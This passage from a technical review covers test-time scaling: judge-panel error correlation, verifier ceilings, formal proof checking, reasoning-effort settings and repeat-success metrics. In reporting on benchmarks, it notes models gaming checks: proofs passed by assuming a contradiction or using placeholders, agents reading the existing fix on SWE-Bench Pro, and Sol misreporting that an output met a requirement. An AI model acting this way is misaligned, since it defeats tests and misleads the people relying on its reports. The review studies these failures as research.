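Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges carries as much information as n independent judges if ρ is 0, and no more than one judge if ρ is 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses, with a ρ of 0.56, so their panel had an effective size of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge. Five much smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy, but their errors were less correlated, with a ρ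 of 0.20.

Choosing frontier judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Adding the five small models to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were often wrong, and the larger panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of the three frontier models alone.

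*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. On 1,000 such questions, the panel had an effective size of 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

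The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on these questions and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two other sets. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge. A user would need some labelled examples to do the same, but those would probably be a better use of money than eight more judges.

### Stronger models and fixed tests

A verifier's false acceptance rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. Stroebl and colleagues reported in 2024 that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often, and Iyengar confirmed this on several programming benchmarks. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between the solve rate and the false acceptance rate was 0.97. This is probably because stronger models make subtler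 mistakes, such as mishandling a rare input that a short test suite doesn't cover.

The effect on a weak spot can be severe. Suppose two models each solve a task 10% of the time and the tests accept every correct program. The model with a false acceptance rate of 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%, while the one with a rate of 31% has a ceiling of 26%. The stronger model's higher solve rate makes up for this on most tasks, but not on those where it remains weak.

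The problem is easier to fix for trained scorers. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. Iyengar then reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, and the difference disappeared. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so its users would have to write more tests. In either case, a user who switches to a new model can't rely on error rates measured with the old one.

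### Gains from better verifiers

Work on better verifiers in 2026 has produced modest gains. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested a method in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, chose among three attempts at each of 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, one each from MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. The average attempt solved 76.1% of issues, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. The verifier's choices solved 78.2%, achieving a quarter of the possible gain over the average attempt.

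The improvement over always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's attempt was only 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500. This could partly be luck, and it required two more attempts per issue as well as the checking. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 recovered about half of the possible gain when it chose among 32 attempts by a much smaller model. That model's success rate was far lower to begin with, and GLM-5.2 was much stronger than the model it was checking.

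A verifier can also save money by checking an attempt while it is under way. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small model that scores each action a coding agent proposes. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks the best. The agent therefore generates extra proposals only at doubtful steps, instead of generating them at every step or making three complete attempts. The cost comparison treats the verifier as free, which is reasonable only if it costs very little to run compared with the agent.

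### Planning attempts and checks together

A user with an imperfect verifier still has to decide how to divide a budget among attempts, a second model and checking. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses the success formula to decide this. It starts with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of tasks with known answers. It uses the pilot results to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then calculates the expected success of each possible plan within the budget and picks the best.

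Iyengar tested SPLIT on existing data from mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents, always scoring the plans on tasks outside the pilot. In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule did badly somewhere:

- Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on mathematics, because small budgets did not cover even one attempt by that model.
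- Making nine judge calls per answer lost 3.8 points on GPQA, and making only one lost 2.6.
- Accepting software patches above a fixed score of 0.5 lost 2.6 points.

SPLIT's loss on mathematics rose from 0.5 to 1.7 points when it treated all errors as independent. On software agents, the version of SPLIT that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task lost 2.4 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold, while the version that let the rates vary lost 0.3. A user would not know in advance which version to trust. An automatic choice between the two lost 0.6 points.

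A simpler way to save is to stop at the first accepted answer, since further attempts can't make that answer more likely to be right. In simulations on programming-contest problems, this cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success rate. Using the savings on tasks that still had no accepted answer raised the overall success rate by about half a percentage point.

SPLIT is less impressive at forecasting success rates. Iyengar compared it with a power law, a standard curve that extends the trend in the pilot. With a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers, the power law kept rising past the ceiling and was off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for SPLIT. With real program tests, SPLIT's advantage shrank to about half a point. The power law was slightly better at forecasting coverage (an error of 2.6 points, against 3.3 for SPLIT) and clearly better when the set-up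 submitted the highest-scoring answer (1.6 against 3.3).

Fixed rules sometimes matched or beat SPLIT's plans too. On programming contests with real tests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model was too small to distinguish from chance. Always using the strongest model was half a point better when all models charged the same price per token. Most of the data also comes from models that are now old. The method is worth piloting when a user will run many similar tasks and doesn't know which simple rule suits them, but the pilot has to use the models and verifier that the user will deploy.

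### Checks that are almost perfect

When a check almost never accepts a wrong answer, the ceiling disappears and the success rate follows coverage. Formal verification comes close to this. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and the model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A computer then checks the proof.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 77 textbook algorithms in three verification languages. Dafny automates much of the proof. Verus works on programs in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory, and Lean requires the most explicit proofs. After each failure, the model received the checker's error messages and could repair its work. A model judge then examined whether each accepted program used the algorithm the task named. The table gives the share of tasks that passed the checker,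 followed by the share that also passed the judge.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 55.8%, 40.3% | 26.0%, 24.7% | 9.1%, 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49.4%, 42.9% | 14.3%, 11.7% | 23.4%, 11.7% |

In Dafny, more than a quarter of Gemini 3 Flash's accepted programs failed the second check. Some avoided the proof by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, or by using a placeholder for a missing proof. Others implemented a simpler algorithm that met the same specification, just as slow and fast sorting methods both produce a sorted list. The second check depends on a model judge, so its verdicts are uncertain.

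Error messages let a model repair an answer instead of starting over. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of repair, as the model soon fixed its syntax errors and could then work on the logic. In Verus, its syntax errors persisted, and in Lean it kept citing theorems that don't exist. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds in all three languages.

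For GPT-OSS-120B, Zhao and colleagues also compared repair with fresh attempts using the same number of answers, for example one chain of 15 rounds against 15 fresh attempts. Repair did not clearly beat fresh attempts in any language, and long chains often did worse. Repair prompts also contain earlier code and error messages, so a comparison at equal token counts would probably favor fresh attempts even more. They did not make this comparison for Gemini 3 Flash. Its steady improvement shows that it can use feedback, but 15 fresh attempts might have done as well.

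AI systems have since become much better at formal proof. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states in Lean 50 main theorems from recent papers, without formal proofs. Within seven weeks, AI systems had proved 40 of them. Entrants could use any budget, make any number of attempts and get help from people, so the result shows what is possible but not how much computation it takes.

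A strict checker can also rule out the tricks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and accepted only formal proofs. Their checker, Comparator, compiles each submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the original statement, rejects placeholders and added assumptions, and rechecks the whole proof from the beginning. A user can therefore keep a rare success without needing a judge to choose among the attempts. GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each, and both still count as proved.

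Even a perfect check can't help if the model never produces a correct answer. A total of 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no proofs, with two to five attempts at each. According to Epoch AI, however, OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October 2026 solved many of these conjectures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Without formal proofs, checking answers can take longer than producing them.

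### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. Their later audit with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. It also found that seven of the other published theorems were false as stated because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. By October 2026, the larger Formal Conjectures library had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

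A small error in a formal statement can change the problem. *h1* (2026) describes a conjecture about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points. The formal version allowed negative areas and let the same point count twice, so proving it would establish nothing about the intended question. A similar flaw arises when the model can edit a definition that the statement uses, because it can then make the statement trivially true.

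Flawed statements account for a larger share of a model's proofs when the sound statements are hard to prove. Suppose 2% of the statements in a collection are flawed in a way that makes them easy to prove, and a model proves 90% of these but only 1% of the sound ones. About 65% of its proofs would then be of flawed statements, although every proof is valid. Feng and colleagues saw this effect with proofs in ordinary language. Of Aletheia's 200 graded answers, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one with a trivial solution. Only the other 13 solved the intended problem.

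An agent can also fail endlessly because the statement it is trying to prove is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that passed several rounds of checking by AI. In each case the agent kept failing and proposed ever larger changes to the proof, until a person found a counterexample. The project recommends having a person review every statement before any proof attempt, and checking the statement again if attempts keep failing.

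## Setting how long the model reasons

Users often try a higher reasoning effort first when a model is weak at a skill, because it only requires changing one word in a request, while extra attempts and verifiers take work to set up. But a user who pays for the top setting and gets a correct answer can't tell whether a cheaper setting would have produced it too. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service, such as car repair, whose buyers can't tell how much they needed even after buying it.

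### How developers train the setting

Effort levels have similar names across providers, but developers produce them in different ways, and some disclose little about their methods. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the program running the model interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit. DeepSeek trained several specialists under different length penalties and then trained DeepSeek-V4 to imitate them. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an effort value on a continuous scale and a penalty for every token.

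Most of these methods make the training reward depend on length. This teaches a model to write more at a higher setting, but doesn't guarantee that it will still solve every task it solved at a lower one. In agent tasks, the setting also affects how much the model plans and how many tools it calls, so two settings can lead to quite different attempts.

### Tasks gained and lost

Sun and colleagues compared settings on eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks required only a single answer to each problem. Models made ten attempts at each of 30 AIME mathematics problems and four at each of 198 GPQA science questions. The other two were agent benchmarks, with 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. To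 save money, the researchers ran each agent task once per setting. They also left out the "max" setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price, so their top setting was "xhigh".

Higher effort usually raised the total score. Between low and xhigh, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 75.7% to 96.7% on AIME and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol already got 96.7% on AIME at low, so it had little left to gain there. But a higher setting did not always produce a higher score. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning turned off, 57.3% at low, and 75.3% at xhigh.

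Total scores don't show how many tasks a model stops solving when it reasons longer. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one terminal task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Each setting was run only once, so such reversals are weak evidence that more reasoning made a model worse at those tasks. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at each setting will succeed at the first and fail at the second 16% of the time. Across 89 such tasks, it would lose about 14 and gain about 14 with no change in ability. Sol's results changed on 13 tasks, split eight to five. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Terminal-Bench's time limits may also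 explain some losses, since longer reasoning leaves less time to finish the task.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort rose from high to xhigh. Even under this stricter rule, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. A user who raises the effort may therefore find that the model fails a task it solved before, but this could also happen if they reran the task at the same setting.

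### The price of unnecessary effort

The cost results are firmer. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of each setting on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort brought no extra success. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increase was usually smaller. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

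In these tests, a higher setting raised costs even on easy tasks, so it acted more like a multiplier than an upper limit that the model reaches only on hard tasks. Sol's average cost for an always-solved SWE-Bench Pro task rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Nearly half of the increase came from input tokens, because Sol made 28.4 model calls per task instead of 14.7 and each call resent the growing record of the work.

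This also explains why turning reasoning off may not save money. On one set of tasks that were always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. Turning reasoning off eliminated the reasoning tokens, but the model took many more steps, and each step added the cost of rereading the record.

### More checking, and answers found elsewhere

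Agents at higher settings spend much of the extra effort checking their own work. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in agents' logs from 30 tasks on each agent benchmark. On terminal tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both its lowest and highest settings, its verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per attempt, although it didn't need the extra checks to pass. On tasks it failed at both settings, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5, and the extra checks didn't help.

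Self-checking can miss an error because the agent checks its work against its own understanding of the task. In a DNA-design task, Sol reported at its highest effort setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. Sol's low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at its top setting but removed something the task required it to keep, while its lower-effort run passed.

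Part of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro came from agents finding the existing fix for a task in the test environment instead of solving the task themselves. They did this more often at higher effort, with Sol looking at the fix on 16% of tasks at low and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues blocked access to these fixes and repeated the tests, the average gain from a model's lowest reasoning setting to its highest fell from about 26 percentage points to about 8, based on their published scores. Sol's gain disappeared, with a score of 59.1% at both settings.

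Each of the 44 tasks is worth 2.3 points, so the result for any single model is uncertain. The scoring also counts a successful run as a failure if it cost more than $5, which penalizes the expensive settings. But all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top setting once the answers were out of reach. A user who chooses an effort level from public benchmark scores may therefore be paying for an ability to find answers that don't exist for their own tasks.

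### Starting low and escalating

If neither the highest nor the lowest setting is right for every task, an alternative is to choose a setting for each task. Sun and colleagues first asked the models to do this from the task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This fits Suvarna and colleagues' finding that models were overconfident when asked to predict their own success.

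A simple rule worked better. The model first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning setting. If an outside check finds that it failed, the model starts over at its highest setting. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from their recorded runs, counting both attempts whenever the model started over. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving across models was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

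On Terminal-Bench, the rule raised the success rate of all eight models but lowered the cost for only four. Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%, and Kimi K3's rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 31%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88%. The rule looks somewhat better if the user's waiting time is counted as a cost. With that time valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, GPT-5.6 Terra's saving grew from 5% to 20%, and Luna went from costing 8% more to costing 5% less. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

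Sun and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the top setting's success rate for every model on every benchmark. It couldn't have solved fewer tasks than the top setting, because it keeps every success at the low setting and uses the recorded top-setting runs for all other tasks. Only the size of the gain and the cost were not known in advance.

The cost depends on whether the first attempts are cheaper than the top-setting attempts they make unnecessary. The rule saves money exactly when:

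average cost at low < share solved at low × average top-setting cost of those solved tasks

If an attempt at low effort costs $1 and the top setting would cost $3 on each task that low effort can solve, the rule saves money as long as low effort solves more than a third of all tasks. It may solve far fewer in a category where the model is weak. Most tasks would then escalate, and the user would pay for a failed attempt before each expensive one. The rule therefore works best on a mix of easy and hard tasks.

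Comparing the rule with a single attempt at the top setting is also unfair, because the rule includes a second attempt and an outside check. A fair alternative should include both. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with the DeepSWE runs, using a fresh second attempt only when the first failed. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
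|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

GLM-5.2's columns differ so little because its lowest reasoning setting is "high". For all five models, two attempts at the top setting solved more tasks than the escalation rule, by 3 to 14 points, but the rule cost 10% to 38% less. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to save money, though it doesn't beat the top setting when both have the same help.

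The rule also compares well with a random mix of the other two policies, in which some tasks get two low attempts and the rest get two top attempts. At the same average cost, the table's figures imply that this mix would solve about 5 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks than the rule for four of the models, and about the same number for GLM-5.2. A user who cares more about solving each task than about cost should still start at the top setting.

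These calculations assume a reliable check. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the precision ceiling applies, and tasks whose wrong answers pass at low effort never reach the top setting. For example, if low effort solves 30% of the tasks in a weak category and the check accepts 10% of wrong answers, the rule would stop with a wrong answer on 7% of the category's tasks before trying higher effort.

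### When longer reasoning hurts

"Inverse scaling" first meant that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In 2025, researchers also began using the term for cases where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. Sun and colleagues also cite work from that year on "overthinking", on easy problems such as 2 + 3 and in software agents. A later comparison of agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Newer models have replaced many of those in the early studies, and in results from 2026, more reasoning sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

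*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) tests reasoning about physics from pictures. A model sees seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin containing balloons and pendulums, and must work out which outside controls caused the changes at each of six steps. On 200 of these questions, GPT-6.1 Sol got all six steps right 59.5% of the time at low effort and 74.0% at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

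Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce with 200 questions. But in the benchmark's main comparison, which used separate runs, Gemini scored 21.5% on the same questions, higher than at either low or high effort. Its scores may vary considerably between runs, or it may score best at a middle setting.

Lin and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can lead a model to consider more details of an image but still misread them, and that a misreading then spoils the later steps. Sol's improvement shows that longer reasoning can nevertheless repair some failures on visual tasks. The results for individual types of apparatus are less informative, because each had only ten questions. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on an apparatus that shows stress in a transparent material, but the fall amounts to only two questions.

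Raising reasoning effort had mostly small effects in *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models at low, medium and high effort. Its 600 computer tasks give an agent outdated or contradictory reports from other agents, and the agent has to find out what is true and put things right. For nine of the models, going from low to high effort changed the success rate by between −0.2 and +7.0 points. The scores have standard errors of one to two points, and only Claude Sonnet 5's rise from 13.8% to 20.8% stands out clearly. Claude Opus 5 gained 1.7 points but cost 42% more to run.

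The tenth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It could take 20 steps per task, and at high effort it used all of them on 89% of tasks. Lai and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning loops that left too little room to act. Raising the limit can help substantially, as it did for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40. Gemini 3.5 Flash might benefit less, because it tended to repeat the same tool calls.

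The largest gains are on a test of scientific judgment. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asks agents to measure a material's thermal properties. An agent designs heating experiments, fits a supplied simulator to the results, and reports a range for each property that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In 38 of the 66 tasks used to compare settings, the simulator lacks some of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The fit can then look excellent even though the answer is wrong, and the agent gets no warning.

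The researchers registered their main predictions before running these tests. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's results on the tasks with missing physics.

| Setting | Typical output tokens per task | Ranges containing the true value | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (default) | 3,500 | 62% | $0.14 |
| High | 5,100 | 76% | $0.28 |
| Xhigh | 47,200 | 97% | $1.54 |
| Max | 75,700 | 93% | $2.96 |

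On a score that penalizes both wide ranges and misses, Opus did 28 times better at xhigh than at its default, so the improvement did not come from reporting wider ranges to be safe. It also named the missing physics in 92% of attempts, up from 35%. Most of the improvement came between high and xhigh, where the output grew ninefold. A user who had tried only the high setting would have seen a modest gain and might have given up on raising effort to fix the problem.

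The apparent dip at max was mostly due to a cap on input tokens. Long reasoning stayed in the conversation, and the model processed it again on every turn. In 33 of 198 attempts across all 66 tasks, Opus reached the cap and failed to submit an answer. When Weston and colleagues doubled the cap for those attempts, the share of ranges containing the true value rose to 99%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also improved at max, by factors of 8 and 11 on the same score. Older and open-weight models showed no detectable gain, but some of these tests were stricter than others. Gemma 4 31B wrote ten times as many tokens with reasoning turned on and did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as many tokens at their higher settings, so their results are weak evidence of what much longer reasoning would do.

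Longer reasoning alone doesn't produce good judgment either. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, nearly as many as Opus at max, but only 38% of its ranges contained the true value. GPT-6 Astra wrote 3,300 tokens, and 94% of its ranges contained the true value. It designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was accurate, for instance by heating the sample gently. Opus at max more often worked out which of its existing data to trust.

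The two clear drops in score across the three benchmarks both involved models from Google's cheaper Flash line, and limits on steps or tokens caused at least some of the apparent harm from reasoning. A user who sees a drop should therefore first check whether the failed attempts hit a limit, as with a flat budget curve. If the attempts finished normally with wrong answers, a lower reasoning setting may do just as well for less money.

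### Reasoning beyond the lengths seen in training

A set-up can also let a model reason for far longer than its developer usually allowed in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that this helps some models and not others. Suppose a developer trains two models, allowing each at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. One may stop improving at about 100,000 tokens, while the other keeps improving at a million or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

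A single enormous training task shouldn't affect which kind a model belongs to, so Tillman doesn't use the longest task as the dividing line. Instead, the line is an amount of computation per task, N, chosen so that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used no more than N. Two measures then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the actual gains with those that the earlier trend would predict:

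performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is an amount of computation above N, and f is a curve fitted to the results below N and extended beyond it. If a model scores 60% at N and 70% at ten times N, where the curve predicts 80%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means that the extra computation does not improve the score.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 stopped improving once they reasoned for about as long as they had in training. Tillman thinks laboratories began to get past that limit only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects the limit to be higher in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize small steps forward, than in fields where progress is hard to see. This matches what AISI saw with larger budgets.

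Developers rarely disclose how much computation they spent on each training task, so outsiders can't determine N. When a model keeps improving after millions of tokens, as some did in AISI's hacking tests, it may be going beyond its training, or its developer may have trained it on tasks that long.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, presents data compatible with both explanations. Performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period, but that number was higher for newer models. MIRI also found that larger models gained more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones. A token budget too large to help last year's model may therefore be worth retesting on its successor, especially if the weak capability involves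 long tasks.

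## Checking that success repeats

A user may have found a compute budget at which the model solves a task it used to fail. That shows the model can succeed, but to hand the task over, the user needs it to succeed repeatedly.

### Repeat success

Repeat success, also written pass^k, is the chance that all of k attempts at a task are correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

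repeat success = pᵏ

Coverage rises with every extra attempt, while repeat success falls.

| Chance of success per attempt | Coverage, 4 attempts | Repeat success, 4 attempts | Repeat success, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 2.6% | nearly 0% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 1.2% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 96% | 82% |

To estimate repeat success from n recorded attempts with c successes, a tester counts the sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

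estimated repeat success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 4, this gives 70/210, or 33%. Putting the observed 80% into the simple formula gives 41%, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

Whether a model succeeds repeatedly across a category of tasks depends heavily on how its successes are distributed among them. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, so about 70% of its successful runs came from tasks it never failed. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs, nine points less, but passed all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4%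 of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

Models with similar coverage can therefore differ greatly in repeat success. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that require a series of calls to web services, with five runs per task. The models' coverage spanned seven percentage points, while their repeat success spanned 44. In coding, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when a model must succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

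### What voting does to consistency

A majority vote among several attempts is a common way to make a model steadier. With three attempts, the majority is right with probability:

majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three attempts are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. A model that is right 80% of the time improves to 90%, but one that is right 40% of the time falls to 35%. More votes enlarge both changes. With 15 votes, the first model rises to 99.6% and the second falls to 21%.

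Voting makes the model more reliable on the strong skill. At p = 80%, four voted answers in a row would all be right 64% of the time, compared with 41% for four single answers, but voting takes three times the computation. On the weak skill, voting makes the model more consistently wrong. The accuracy gap between the two skills grows from 40 points to 54, so applying the same vote to everything makes the model more uneven.

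These figures assume that the attempts are independent, that a program can tell when two answers match, and that all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. The last assumption matters most for weak skills. If the wrong answers were all different and the program broke ties at random, voting over three attempts would raise a 40% success rate to 50%. A user can look at the wrong answers to see which case applies. Voting works better when the errors are scattered than when the same error repeats, as with the wind direction in Elorian's flag question.

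Voting may not raise a model's average accuracy across a whole category of tasks. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with two possible answers, as the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60% of its tasks and a 15% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, and a very large vote also scores 60%, getting the same tasks right every time. For agents whose errors share common causes, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a minimum error rate that no rule for combining their votes can get below.

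### Whether newer models are more reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton researchers used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 research tasks for a general assistant, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.)

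Their twelve metrics cover four properties. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. The overall reliability score averages only the first three, because averaging in safety could hide rare but disastrous failures.

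Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Outcomes varied between runs even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever possible.

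The metric for consistent outcomes needs care. For each task, it is:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90%, its underlying consistency would be 0.64 both before and after.

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task in one group of 18. In another group of 48, it solved 15 tasks every time and 11 some of the time. The formula gives the first group a perfect 1.00 and the second, where the model was useful, 0.80.

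Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure consistency separately from accuracy. They point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its users can route those tasks elsewhere. But this means that a user can't read the consistency score as the chance of getting the work done. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but another part of the explanation may be that a small model can score well by failing the same tasks every time.

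McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute seem to have found the opposite, since newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks. But their measure excluded tasks that a model always failed.

Suppose an old model never solves five of ten tasks and solves the other five 60% of the time, while a new model solves all ten 80% of the time. Reliability on reachable tasks rises from 60% to 80%. Outcome consistency falls from 0.52 to 0.36, because the old model got a full consistency score on the five tasks it always failed. The change a user would notice is the rise in repeat success over five runs, from 4% to 33%.

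The two studies also used different credit rules and tasks. The institute counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, so a model could fail several times within a successful attempt. Its tasks were mostly technical, while the Princeton agents had to finish open-ended research or deal with a customer. The Princeton score also included factors such as erratic costs. Rabanser and colleagues used only one set-up per benchmark, and another might have produced a different profile. Neither study therefore establishes how reliable a new model will be on someone's own tasks.

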